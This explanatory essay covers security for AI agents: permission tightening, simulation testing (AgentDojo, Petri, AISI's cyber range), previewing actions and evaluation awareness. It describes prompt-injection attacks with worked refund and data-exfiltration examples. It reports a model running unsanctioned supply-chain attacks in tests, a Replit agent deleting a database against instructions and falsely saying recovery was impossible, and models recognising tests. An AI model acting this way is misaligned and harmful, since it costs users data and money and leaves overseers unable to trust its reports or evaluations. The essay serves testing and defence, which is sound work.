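# Simulation, automatic permission tightening, drift detection and action records for AI agents

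## The proposal and the agents it is meant for

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by choosing and making tool calls in a loop. A tool call is a structured request to run a command, query a database, send a message or use another service. These calls take effect in real systems, so an error can delete a record or pay out money. Organizations that use agents therefore look for ways to test them before deployment, limit what they can access, detect changes in their behavior and reconstruct their actions afterwards.

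Graham Neray, a co-founder of Oso and its chief executive at the time, combined these aims in one proposal. Oso sold authorization software, which decides who may do what inside an application. In *You Can't Secure What You Can't Categorize*, an Oso post on classifying agents, Neray wrote that people won't trust agents without "infrastructure that doesn't exist yet", and he named its four parts: simulation to test dangerous paths, enforcement that tightens permissions automatically, detection that catches drift, and visibility into what happened.

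Neray's proposal, which Oso's index of its posts dates to January 30, 2026, described each part in only a phrase. Four days later he added a little detail. He wrote that the simulations should run before deployment and give the agent both realistic and hostile inputs, and that permissions should shrink continuously based on observed behaviour. Monitoring, alerts and audit trails should let a security team trace what happened, why it happened and what to change.

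Neray had a commercial interest in his proposal. The January post promotes Oso for Agents, a product then in development, and Oso had launched a product for supervising coding agents three days earlier. BetaKit's *Tiny buys Oso Cloud’s assets for $1.9 million* reports that the holding company Tiny bought the assets of Oso's authorization business in October 2026 for C$1.9 million, and that Neray and some of his colleagues joined the software company Temporal. *Fast-growing Temporal hires team from NYC startup Oso* (Cook, 2026) reports that Temporal hired them to build security controls for AI agents, so he still works in the market that his proposal describes.

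### How an agent acts

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, give a simple example of an agent's work. A user asks the agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarize what happened and save the summary to a text file. The agent runtime, which is the software around the model, sends the model this request and a description of the available tools. The model returns a call to the email search tool. The runtime executes the call and adds the result to the model's next input. The model then uses the result to request particular messages, composes a summary and calls the tool that writes files. This repeats until the model returns an answer without a tool call. No programmer specified this sequence, and a different search result could have led to a different one.

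Each tool call needs a permission, which is the right to perform a given operation on a given resource, such as reading one mailbox. A credential, such as a password or access token, gets an agent into a system, but OpenAI notes in *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) that a valid credential does not determine which actions its holder may take. A policy determines this through rules for whether a tool call goes ahead, fails or waits for a person's decision. The policy gate, a component outside the model, applies the policy by checking each call before the runtime executes it.

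One could instead train or instruct the model to respect the policy. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that security engineers do not want to rely on this because a model follows a policy only with some probability. If a check correctly refuses 99 percent of unauthorized requests, an attacker can search for the 1 percent that get through. The model also reads its instructions and its working material as one stream of text, so an email or web page can contain a sentence that the model wrongly follows as an order. This attack is known as prompt injection. A gate in ordinary code applies the same rule whatever the model has read.

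The gate can check a call only against the information the call contains. A request to refund 40 dollars on a particular order shows what the agent is trying to do. Some browser agents, however, act through clicks and keystrokes, which reveal little about the intended action, so a rule about clicks at certain points on a screen would protect very little.

### Four types of system

Neray's classification is based on how much of the work a language model controls. His example is a retailer that wants happy customers to leave reviews and wants to put things right for unhappy ones.

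| Type | Who sets the order of steps | What happens to customer feedback | What the operator knows in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated workflow | Code | A conventional machine-learning model scores the sentiment; code then sends a template message or opens a support ticket | Every action the system can take |
| LLM workflow | Code | The branches stay the same, but a language model writes the apology or summarizes the customer's history | The actions, but not the wording |
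| Agentic workflow | Code for some steps, the model for the rest | Code sorts the feedback; for complaints, the model picks among reading the history, sending email and writing to the support queue | The bounds of the possible paths, but not the path |
| Agent | The model | The model receives the raw feedback and handles it from start to finish | Which tools the model can reach, but not whether or how it will use them |

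The scheme adapts an earlier one by Wade Foster, co-founder of the automation company Zapier, but defines "agentic workflow" differently. Foster applies the term to a system that uses a language model in several steps while code still fixes their order. Neray requires that the model control at least part of the order, because a security team must then reason about every path the model might take. He also advises treating any such system as a full agent unless someone can point to a fixed control that bounds it. On that advice, the last two types raise the same security problem in different degrees, and "AI agent" here covers both.

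The gradation overstates how much an operator knows at the safe end. Even the fully automated version depends on a sentiment score, so if a sarcastic complaint scores as praise, the system will ask an angry customer for a review. The operator can list every action in advance without knowing which one a given customer will get. In an LLM workflow, wording can also have the effect of an action. An apology that promises a refund, for example, may bind the retailer or at least lead to a dispute. The difference past Neray's line is the number of possible paths. Three tools and a maximum of five calls allow 363 different sequences, not counting variations in what each call contains.

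### Harm from permitted requests

Neray introduces his argument with the case of an agent that a large, unnamed gaming company built to help engineers with production failures. For weeks it sorted alerts, found causes and suggested repairs. It had permission to query the company's internal monitoring system for context. While working on one difficult problem, it sent so many queries that the monitoring system stopped working. No attacker or stolen credential was involved. The company shut the agent down and lost its help.

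The evidence is thin. Neray retells what he learned in a meeting with the company's vice-president of engineering, in a post that promotes a remedy, and he gives no request counts or logs. The mechanism is ordinary, though, and software without a language model has overloaded servers in the same way. The case matters because a simple policy gate would not have prevented the overload, since each query, taken alone, was a permitted operation on a permitted resource. Only a rule that counted requests over time could have refused the ones that did the damage. Removing the permission would have stopped the overload, but it would also have stopped the agent's useful work, which required the monitoring data.

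### The retailer's agent

Neray's retailer gives its agent three tools, which read customer history, send email and write to the support queue. From here on, the example also includes a refund tool that is not in Neray's version. This tool lets the agent move money and raises the number of possible sequences of up to five calls from 363 to 1,364.

Suppose a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The agent reads the customer's history, finds the order, refunds it and sends an apology. A second customer's message contains a complaint and an instruction to refund every order of the past year and email the purchase history to a new address. If the agent follows that instruction, it uses the same three tools with the same credentials as it did for the lamp, but the contents of the calls differ. A policy consisting only of "the agent may issue refunds and send email" will allow both requests.

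### Least privilege

The usual answer to this problem comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), in which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles for secure systems. One of them, least privilege, holds that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their chief reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that it helps investigators, because fewer programs could have been responsible when someone misuses a privilege. Another principle, complete mediation, requires a check on every access, and a policy gate applies this to tool calls.

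In the broken lamp case, least privilege would let the agent read one customer's history, write to that customer's known address, open at most one ticket and refund no more than the price of one order. A conventional staff account would more likely let it read every customer's history, write to any address and issue refunds up to a generous limit. Oso's *Least Privilege Manifesto*, which Neray published in February 2026, attributes this gap to the labour of understanding each person's job, matching it to the permissions of every system and withdrawing access whenever the job changes. He proposes using software to do this work automatically, and Oso was selling such software.

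Besides the labour involved, setting permissions for an agent is difficult because the right set is not known until the task is. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with phone apps. An Android app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can declare in advance which permissions it needs, and others can inspect the code to check. An agent has no fixed program to inspect. If a user asks it to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects, it needs to open that issue and write in one comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, it still needs to read but no longer needs to write. By the second request, the agent may already have read text from strangers that could distort any judgement about which permissions it needs.

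### How much access goes unused

For its *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), Oso and the data-security company Cyera tried to measure how far ordinary workplaces are from least privilege. They examined 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion application permissions over 90 days and found that workers used 4 percent of the permissions.

For that figure, Oso defines a permission as a pair of an action and a type of resource, such as "edit" and "sales opportunity", and counts it as used if a worker uses it at least once in 90 days. A worker who may read 500 records and opens one has used the whole permission, so the figure misses this excess access. Oso therefore reports a separate figure for individual records, which shows that workers touched 9 percent of the sensitive data they could access.

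Much of the 96 percent comes from people who never opened the application. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) reports that only 4 in 100 workers took any action in most of the applications, and that those who did used 17 percent of their permissions. If a company gives an agent the account of someone who uses an application regularly, the relevant share of unused permissions is therefore nearer 83 percent than 96, which is still high. Cyera also writes that 13 percent of workers can reach regulated data and that 31 percent can modify or delete it, which cannot both be true. Oso applies the 31 percent to sensitive data, a different category.

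Both companies sell products for finding or reducing excess access, and Oso's press release *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026) presents the study as their joint work and names no outside funder. An earlier version of the study's page, also titled *Least Privilege Research Report 2026*, ends by claiming that Oso for Agents automates simulations, visibility, alerts and controls, much of which Neray's January post treats as still to be built. The study sampled organizations that had already invested in access or data security. Neray infers that the average company is almost certainly worse off, which may be right, but the study did not sample average companies. He also hoped to find excess access. In Oso's *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are*, he recalls promising his staff that he would shave his head if systems did not turn out to be grossly over-permissioned.

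A more serious problem is that an unused permission may still be necessary. Cyera claims that a company can revoke unused access without anyone noticing, but the published findings describe only what workers used. They include no trial in which a company revoked the unused permissions and checked what broke. A ninety-day record can miss the year-end accounts, an annual audit, restoring a backup after a failure, or the week in which one employee covers for another. The retailer's agent might issue no refunds above 200 dollars for a quarter and then need to issue hundreds after a product recall. Use is also an imperfect guide to which permissions are safe to keep, since the gaming company's agent used its monitoring permission heavily and did harm with it.

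The study also did not measure agents. According to the press release, agents will exercise every capability available to them, but on its own page Oso labels its comparison of human and agent access as illustrative and "not a direct finding". The concern holds even if that prediction is wrong, because a permission the agent never uses in normal work is still available to anyone who manages to inject an instruction.

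### What official and research bodies ask for

Neray's list is more credible if people who don't sell access control recommend similar measures. The closest independent counterpart is the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026). It followed a meeting in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI developers, government safety institutes and universities. A companion report on agents sets out ten principles, four of which correspond roughly to Neray's parts: validated deployment to simulation, least privilege to tighter permissions, runtime assurance to drift detection, and auditability to visibility. The other six include traceable identity, human oversight and interruptibility (the ability to stop an agent while it runs). The January proposal doesn't include interruptibility, although the gaming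 company could do nothing except stop the agent. Neray did recommend a kill switch in his post of February 3.

Bengio and colleagues partly disagree with Neray about what is missing. They find that the practices and evidence behind the ten principles vary considerably in maturity, and that some already have workable tools. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to adopt these methods. If they are right, part of the infrastructure that Neray called nonexistent already existed, but people were not using it.

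Six government agencies take a view closer to his. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced their joint guidance on May 1, together with the US National Security Agency and the cyber security authorities of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), the agencies acknowledge that security tools for agents have gaps and that standards are immature. They call strict adherence to least privilege critical and describe how permissions go wrong when a system checks them only once. In one hypothetical case, an agent that handles customer support tickets relies on approvals stored at start-up. An attacker who takes over a scheduling component can then use account functions that should have required a fresh check for each request.

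The agencies also cover the other three parts. They ask for continuous monitoring and regular evaluations, including exercises in which testers attack the agent, Cybersecurity Dive reported. *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, also lists logging of agents' behaviour and tool use. The agencies see weaknesses in these measures, because models may behave differently during an evaluation and an attacker who acts through a trusted agent leaves audit logs that look legitimate.

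Broad support for least privilege does not imply support for software that adjusts permissions by itself, and the agencies' current advice is more cautious than anything in Neray's post. They advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to have a person approve actions where an error would have serious consequences. A retailer following this advice would have a member of staff approve the agent's refunds, and would have to decide whether reading customers' purchase histories counts as non-sensitive work.

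## Testing dangerous paths in a simulated environment

The retailer can use a simulation to find out how its agent would treat the customer who asks for a year of refunds, without risking any money. In a simulation, an agent works with imitation tools, data or users, so its actions have no real effect. The retailer would keep the model, instructions and tool descriptions it plans to deploy, and replace only the systems behind the tools.

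### One test from start to finish

The retailer first chooses a harm and describes it precisely enough for a tester to check for it in the records of a run. Two such descriptions are "the agent refunds more than one order in response to one complaint" and "the agent sends a purchase history to an address that is not on the customer's account". "The agent misuses refunds" is too vague.

Attacks on other agents can suggest which harms to test for. After twelve months of attacking AI systems to find weaknesses, Microsoft's AI Red Team added seven kinds of failure to its list. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes one in which an attacker plants text early in a session to bias the agent's later decisions, although no single step looks wrong. For example, a customer might say in a first message that the shop always refunds related orders together,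 then ask for the refunds three messages later. Tests of the model alone will not reveal this, so the retailer has to run the whole system through a complete task. The red team succeeded most consistently at getting around human approval, for example by wearing reviewers down with requests. If the retailer's staff approve refunds, the test should include that step.

The tester then builds a scenario, such as a customer with eleven past orders, a broken lamp and a complaint that contains the injected instruction. The tester also writes a version of the complaint without the instruction, because an agent that refuses every refund would pass a test for excessive refunds and still be useless. The imitation refund tool returns a confirmation and adds the amount to a test ledger, and the imitation email tool stores each message instead of sending it. If the agent asks the customer a question, a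 script or a second language model supplies the answer.

A model can respond differently to the same input, so the tester runs each version many times and keeps a trace of every run, an ordered record of its inputs, model outputs, tool calls and results. Simple code can count the refunds in the ledger, but a person or another language model has to judge whether an apology misleads the customer.

Suppose the agent refunds the whole year's orders in 12 of 200 runs. The retailer could reword the agent's instructions or limit the refund tool to one order per complaint. The limit would end the excessive refunds, but the traces might show that the agent still attempts them in 6 percent of runs. Those attempts matter because an agent that follows the injected instruction may also email the purchase history. After the change, the retailer runs both versions of the complaint again, along with new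 messages that nobody looked at while making the repair, to check that the change works for more than one wording.

### Tools that a language model invents

The quickest way to imitate a tool is to have a language model make up its results. ToolEmu, an early benchmark, did this to test how agents handle instructions that leave out important details. According to *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a language model in ToolEmu writes a plausible result for each tool call, and a language model also scores the finished run against informal criteria. Testers can cover many tools with little effort because they don't have to program a simulated bank or mail server.

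The drawback is that the invented results may be incorrect or inconsistent. The simulator might report a balance of 80 dollars and then, two calls later, accept a payment of 300. A person therefore has to check whether a real service could have produced the results that led to a failure, and whether the failure would have caused harm outside the simulation. Debenedetti and colleagues also point out that a prompt injection written to fool the agent might fool the model that imitates the tool, or the model that scores the run.

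### Services written in code

AgentDojo avoids this problem because its services are ordinary programs. It has four environments, for office work, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking, and their 74 tools read and change stored data. If the agent adds an appointment to the calendar, later calls will find it there. The benchmark pairs each of its 97 user tasks with every attacker goal from the same environment, which gives 629 security cases. In one banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the data contains planted instructions to send an attacker as much money as possible. After the run, code inspects the data and checks separately whether the agent did the user's task and whether the attacker got the money.

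In 2024, the models that Debenedetti and colleagues tested solved fewer than 66 percent of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25 percent of cases, and a separate detector for injected text lowered that to 8 percent. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, because weaker ones often accepted the attacker's instruction but failed to carry it out. A low attack success rate can therefore be a sign of incompetence. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a partial remedy in AgentDojo, which can give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary task to see whether the agent can do it.

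Later work found other ways the scores can mislead. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives an example in which the planted text replaced the contents of the bill the agent had to pay. No agent could have completed that task, so the failure was a fault of the test. In trials for *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack succeeded under AgentDojo's default instructions, but the traces showed that agents often put off financial actions when the request lacked details. The researchers therefore added instructions telling the agent to act more independently, and in a further analysis they counted attempts at the harmful action even when the agent got the details wrong.

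AgentDojo's tasks are also simpler than much real work. An agent asked to pay a bill can tell from the request alone that it must read a file and then send money. According to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan because of what it finds. A defence can therefore do well by holding the agent to its original plan. It can also do well by making the agent ignore every instruction in outside material, since AgentDojo contains hardly any that the agent should follow.

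Their successor benchmark has 60 tasks and 560 security cases in shopping, software projects and daily life. In every task, the agent must adjust its plan and follow at least one legitimate instruction from outside, such as a prompt to log in on a checkout page. The average task involves 7.1 steps and 3.17 applications, compared with 3.49 and 1.38 in AgentDojo. Li and colleagues tested ten defences and concluded that almost all either let too many attacks through or blocked too much useful work.

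A tester needs to score both attacks and completed tasks, as the results for the defence CaMeL show. CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program with rules about where data may go. On AgentDojo, it stops nearly all attacks while the agent still completes many tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026), which presents another benchmark for such defences, notes that in the results reported for CaMeL on AgentDyn, no attacks succeeded with any model, but the agent also completed no tasks. A defence with those results would stop fraudulent refunds at the retailer, but it would also keep the agent from issuing legitimate ones.

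Simulated services written in code behave consistently, but they can fail only in the ways a programmer has built in. A simulation of the gaming company's monitoring system that answered every query immediately would never have overloaded, and the agent would have passed the test.

### Copies of real systems

A copy of the monitoring system might have exposed the problem if it had similar capacity and a similar load. Such a copy runs the same software as the original, usually with invented data. It can reproduce slow responses, odd error messages and interactions between services that nobody thought to program into an imitation.

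Zero Energy, a network that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built to test models' hacking ability, illustrates the effort a realistic copy requires. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the network's designers planted no route for an attacker, so a model had to find its own way in. AISI told the models to break in, so the test measured their ability, not whether an agent would misbehave during ordinary work.

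Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the network and expected no model released in 2026 to defeat it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost 168 dollars. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every run it completed, but its median run took 42.6 hours and cost 429 dollars. The older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards.

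Even this copy differed from a real company in ways that affect the result. It had no staff watching for intruders, no ordinary users and no cloud services. AISI had turned off one Windows security feature that did not work well on the simulated machines. An error in a router's configuration also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. A tester has to check the simulation for such errors as well as look for the agent's failures.

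A retailer's copy could be much smaller, with a duplicate of the shop's order system and a payment service that moves no money. It would need its own credentials and would have to be disconnected from live services so that tests couldn't reach a real system.

### Automated search for scenarios

Testers who write every scenario by hand will mostly find failures they have already imagined. Petri, a tool that Anthropic published in October 2025, gives part of this work to language models. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describes three roles. The target is the model under test. An auditor model invents a situation for the target and simulates everything around it, including the user, the tools and their results. A judge model then assesses the conversation for the behaviour in question.

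The auditor starts from a short brief called a seed instruction. For the retailer, it might be "play a customer who tries, over several messages, to get refunds for orders that had no fault". The auditor invents the customer, the orders and the refund tool's replies. If the agent refuses, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reports that Petri 2.0 included 181 seed instructions at release.

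This search is good at showing that a failure can happen, but it does not directly measure how often. If the auditor fails four times and succeeds on the fifth approach, the last conversation is weak evidence of what ordinary customers would cause. *Improving Evaluation Realism* therefore disabled the return to earlier points when measuring rates. Petri also has ToolEmu's weakness because a language model invents its tools, and a wrong or inconsistent result can reveal to the target that the situation is not real.

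The auditor's skill and the setting also affect the outcome. *ANCHOR* (2026) presents a system in which a specially trained auditor tests commercial coding agents that carry out real actions in a live environment. In the paper's own comparison, the agents refused none of the auditor's requests, while models tested with Petri refused between 20 and 79 percent. The two systems differ in several ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of live tools, but it does show that a model that behaves well under one automated auditor may not under another.

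### AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI used a modified version of Petri to test GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model in September 2026. The test followed several incidents, one of them at AISI, in which models taking part in a hacking exercise attacked real systems outside it. Some were supply-chain attacks, which reach a target by tampering with software it depends on. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) measured how often the model would carry out such an attack without being asked.

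Each scenario imitated a difficult hacking exercise. The instructions named the networks the model was allowed to attack. Earlier attempts had failed, and the internet appeared to be reachable by accident. The researchers had a language model write 100 scenarios and ran each one five times, with a limit of 200 turns. In most runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was the auditor and invented the result of every command.

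Most scenarios began with a summary of earlier work, like those that agent runtimes produce when a long task no longer fits into the model's input. Supplying a ready-made summary let the researchers start the model late in a long task without running the hours of work before it. They also gave the auditor small programs for tasks it often got wrong, such as calculating file fingerprints, and told it to correct a result when the target detected an error. Language models judged the traces, and people checked those judgements.

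The main measure was the share of runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an open-source project outside the permitted networks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios. The article describes these as completed attacks, but in the AISI report they include attempts that the project's simulated maintainer blocked. Some runs reached their limit before attempting delivery, so longer runs could have produced higher rates.

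The researchers then reran the ten scenarios that had most often led to attacks in early testing, with one sentence added to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." The number of attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. If the runs were independent, 4 in 49 would be compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 19 percent. The clearer instruction helped a great deal, but some attacks still occurred, so it could not replace a control outside the model that blocks connections to other networks.

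How the user was simulated also mattered. In the same ten scenarios under the original instructions, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission in 82 percent of runs. It always received the same automatic reply telling it to continue and use its best judgement, and it treated this as permission in 44 percent of runs. Souly and colleagues used that reply because it is the default in a common testing program. Many real agents also run with no one there to answer, so testers should check what an agent does when its question gets no real answer.

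The researchers wrote the scenarios to bring out the behaviour and turned off the filters that OpenAI uses to block it, so the rate of 29.2 percent does not estimate how often GPT-6 Astra does this in normal use. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that they did this deliberately to see what the model would attempt if nothing intervened. The difference between the models is more informative than the rate, but the researchers could not say how much of the increase came from GPT-6 Astra suspecting more often that it was in a simulation.

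### How many runs are enough

A failure that occurs in 29 percent of runs soon shows up. Rare failures are harder to find, and a retailer that handles thousands of complaints has reason to worry about them. Let *p* be the probability of a failure in one run. The probability that one run goes well is then 1 − *p*, and the probability that *n* independent runs all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

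1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a failure happens on average once in 1,000 runs, a tester who does 500 runs has about a 39 percent chance (1 − 0.999^500) of seeing it at least once. A 95 percent chance requires about 3,000 runs.

| Runs | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100 failure | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 failure | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 failure | Upper bound on the failure rate if no run fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
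| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% | 3% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | nearly 100% | 95% | 26% | 0.1% |

The last column shows how high the failure rate *p* could still be after *n* runs without a failure. This upper bound is usually found by solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives the failure rate at which such a series would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring. For small *p*, the left side is close to e^(−*pn*), so *pn* is close to 3 and the 95 percent upper bound is about 3/*n*. After 500 clean runs, the retailer can rule out failure rates above roughly 0.6 percent at that level of confidence. If it handles 10,000 complaints a month, that rate would still mean 60 failures.

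The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the agent's real work. Repeated runs of the same scenario are often not independent. Suppose one complaint in 1,000 contains a phrase that always makes the agent fail. Running each of 100 complaints five times gives 500 runs but only 100 chances to include the phrase, so the chance of discovering the problem is 10 percent, rather than the 39 percent that 500 different complaints would give. If someone attacks the agent, its real work no longer resembles the runs, because the attacker looks for the phrase and uses it every time. An automated search for such phrases is more useful against attackers than a large random sample.

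A clean result is also weaker evidence if the agent often refuses to do the work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models frequently refused some of the work. A run that ends in a refusal may never reach the point where sabotage is possible, so it should not count fully towards *n*. OpenAI likewise warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

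The number of runs affects the choice of simulation. At Zero Energy's median price for GPT-6.2 Astra, 3,000 runs would cost about half a million dollars. Short tasks with coded services cost far less, so a tester can use them for large numbers of runs and keep the detailed copy for a few important cases. AISI has published a tool called optstop that helps divide such a budget by continuing tests where the result is still uncertain and stopping them where the estimate is precise enough. After any change to the model or its instructions, the count has to start again because the old runs tested a different agent.

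### Previewing a single action

Tests before deployment cannot cover every situation, so an operator may also want to preview a particular action while the agent is working. For example, if the retailer's agent is about to refund several orders after a product recall, the runtime could hold the tool call, predict its effects and send the result to a policy gate or a member of staff. There are several ways to produce this preview, but all of them omit something.

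In a dry run, the tool checks a request and reports the planned changes without making them. The refund tool might report that the call covers 40 orders totaling $3,200, which would reveal that the agent was about to refund a year's purchases instead of one lamp. The preview shows only what the tool's author built it to show, so it may not reveal that the bank will reject a payment. The order could also change between the preview and the refund. A dry run also checks only one call at a time, so it would not have predicted the gaming company's overload.

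**Copies of data.** A runtime can instead carry out the action on a copy of the database or files and compare the copy before and after. This reveals effects that the tool's author did not think to report. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a case in which a user asked Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, to move files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked and moved the files one by one to a place that did not exist, which destroyed them. It then saw that the original folder was empty and concluded that the move had succeeded. Had the agent's commands been run on a copy first, counting the files would have revealed the problem before any real files were lost. Something other than the agent has to do the count, because the agent misread the same evidence.

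A copy can be out of date, and it does not include the reactions of anyone outside it. The retailer can see in a copied database that an order is now marked "refunded", but not whether the customer has already disputed the charge with the bank. Copies of customer data need the same protection as the original.

A database transaction groups several changes so that the system keeps either all of them or none. The agent can make its changes inside a transaction, a program can check the result, and the database discards the changes if the check fails. This works well for records inside one database, but it cannot undo an email the agent has sent or a payment another company has received. Holding a transaction open while a person decides whether to keep the changes can also block other work on the same records.

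Unlike a preview, undoing a change corrects a mistake only after it has taken effect. In an incident that Vanlightly describes, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database despite an instruction to change nothing. The agent told the customer, Jason Lemkin, that restoring it was impossible. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered the data. Recovery worked because it did not depend on the agent's account of the situation. Vanlightly recommends keeping backups that the agent cannot alter, older versions of data and a log that records each operation before it takes effect. He also notes that reading an email cannot be undone. Microsoft advises operators to require stricter approval for actions that are harder to reverse, which would mean stricter approval for the refunds and emails than for edits to a support ticket.

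**Models that predict effects.** When neither a copy nor a dry run is available, a model could predict what an action will do. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on safe agents, lists such a model among an agent's basic components. The agent, or a separate program, could compare the likely effects of several plans before choosing one. These predictions are still guesses, because the model has incomplete information about the system. For example, a language model might correctly predict that a query will return server statistics but miss the risk of overloading the monitoring system, because it has no way of knowing that the system is close to its limit. An attacker's text in the input could also mislead the model, just as it could mislead ToolEmu's simulator.

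### Products and research code

Much of the software for testing before deployment is free, although most of it comes from research. Inspect Evals, an open collection of tests for AI models, includes AgentDojo as a package that a developer can install. The US government's AI safety institute extended AgentDojo for a joint exercise with its British counterpart. According to *agentdojo inspect*, the extension added a command-line environment for agents and attacks that try to take large amounts of data. The code for AgentDyn is also public. AgentDojo and AgentDyn are benchmarks for comparing models and defences, and neither contains the retailer's tools, customers or refund rules. A developer can copy their structure but has to write those parts.

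Petri is closer to a general tool, because a new seed instruction is enough to start testing a different situation. It is open source, but AISI adapted an internal version for its work on GPT-6 Astra. AISI's researchers put considerable effort into making the simulations convincing. Zero Energy is a test facility that AISI built for its own evaluations.

Oso's product was the closest commercial match to what Neray had asked for. On its product page, Oso claimed that customers could run simulated attacks against their real tools in a staging system (a copy for testing), and that the product could later roll back an agent's harmful changes. A picture of the product shows four scenarios, including unauthorized ticket deletion and prompt injection, with three passes and one failure. Oso gives no detection rates on the page and does not explain how the product would reverse an email or a payment.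 The product's future has been uncertain since the sale of Oso's assets.

Tools for previewing or undoing a single action are more mature, because they are much older than AI agents. Transactions, backups and versioned storage are standard features of databases and file systems, and many administrative programs offer a dry run. The retailer would still have to connect these features to its agent's runtime and decide, for each tool the agent can call, which result should stop the call.

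## When simulated results mislead and tests reach real systems

The retailer's test can go wrong in two ways. The agent may behave differently with real customers than it did in the simulation, or the test may reach real systems that the tester meant to exclude.

### What a simulation leaves out

An imitation order system contains only what the tester put into it, so it may lack the half-finished refunds, staff notes and orders already disputed with the bank that a real system contains. The agent's next tool call may depend on any of these. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) note that a coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one run that depend on or change something outside the conversation. They add that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. A simulation in which every tool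 works therefore leaves out a common cause of misbehaviour.

Invented data can also make the work too easy. If the details in every complaint match the database, the agent never has to decide which is wrong. Most simulated complaints also start with no earlier messages, while a real one may follow weeks of emails, any of which could contain a misleading remark about how the shop handles refunds.

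Simulated customers can be too cooperative. A language model that plays a customer may supply the order number when asked, accept the first offer and never change its story. Real customers sometimes ignore questions, contradict themselves or threaten to sue. If the agent gives larger refunds under pressure, a test will reveal this only if the simulated customer applies pressure.

### Tests that models recognize

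A model may also work out that it is in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This distorts the result only if the model then acts differently. Let *a* be the share of test runs in which the agent recognizes the test, *r* its failure rate when it does not, and *s* its failure rate when it does. The tester measures

(1 − *a*)*r* + *as*.

If *r* is also the failure rate in real use, the measurement is wrong by *a*(*s* − *r*). Suppose the agent recognizes 80 percent of the tests and refunds too much in 1 percent of those and 6 percent of the others. The measured failure rate will be 2 percent when the real one is 6 percent. More runs would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error. The test can also overstate the failure rate, because an agent that treats its actions as harmless may behave worse in a test than in real use.

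Several studies have measured how well models can tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. The score was the probability that a model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. In an earlier benchmark, Needham and colleagues (2025) found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

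These scores measure how well a model can recognize tests when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what it would recognize unprompted. That limit holds only if the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested. Williams and colleagues measured both GPT-5.2's ability to recognize tests and its unprompted use of that ability. A separate copy of the model classified each transcript as a test or real use. Other monitors searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will check or grade its work.

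| Measure | Real conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A second copy of the model classifies the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| The model writes that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) |
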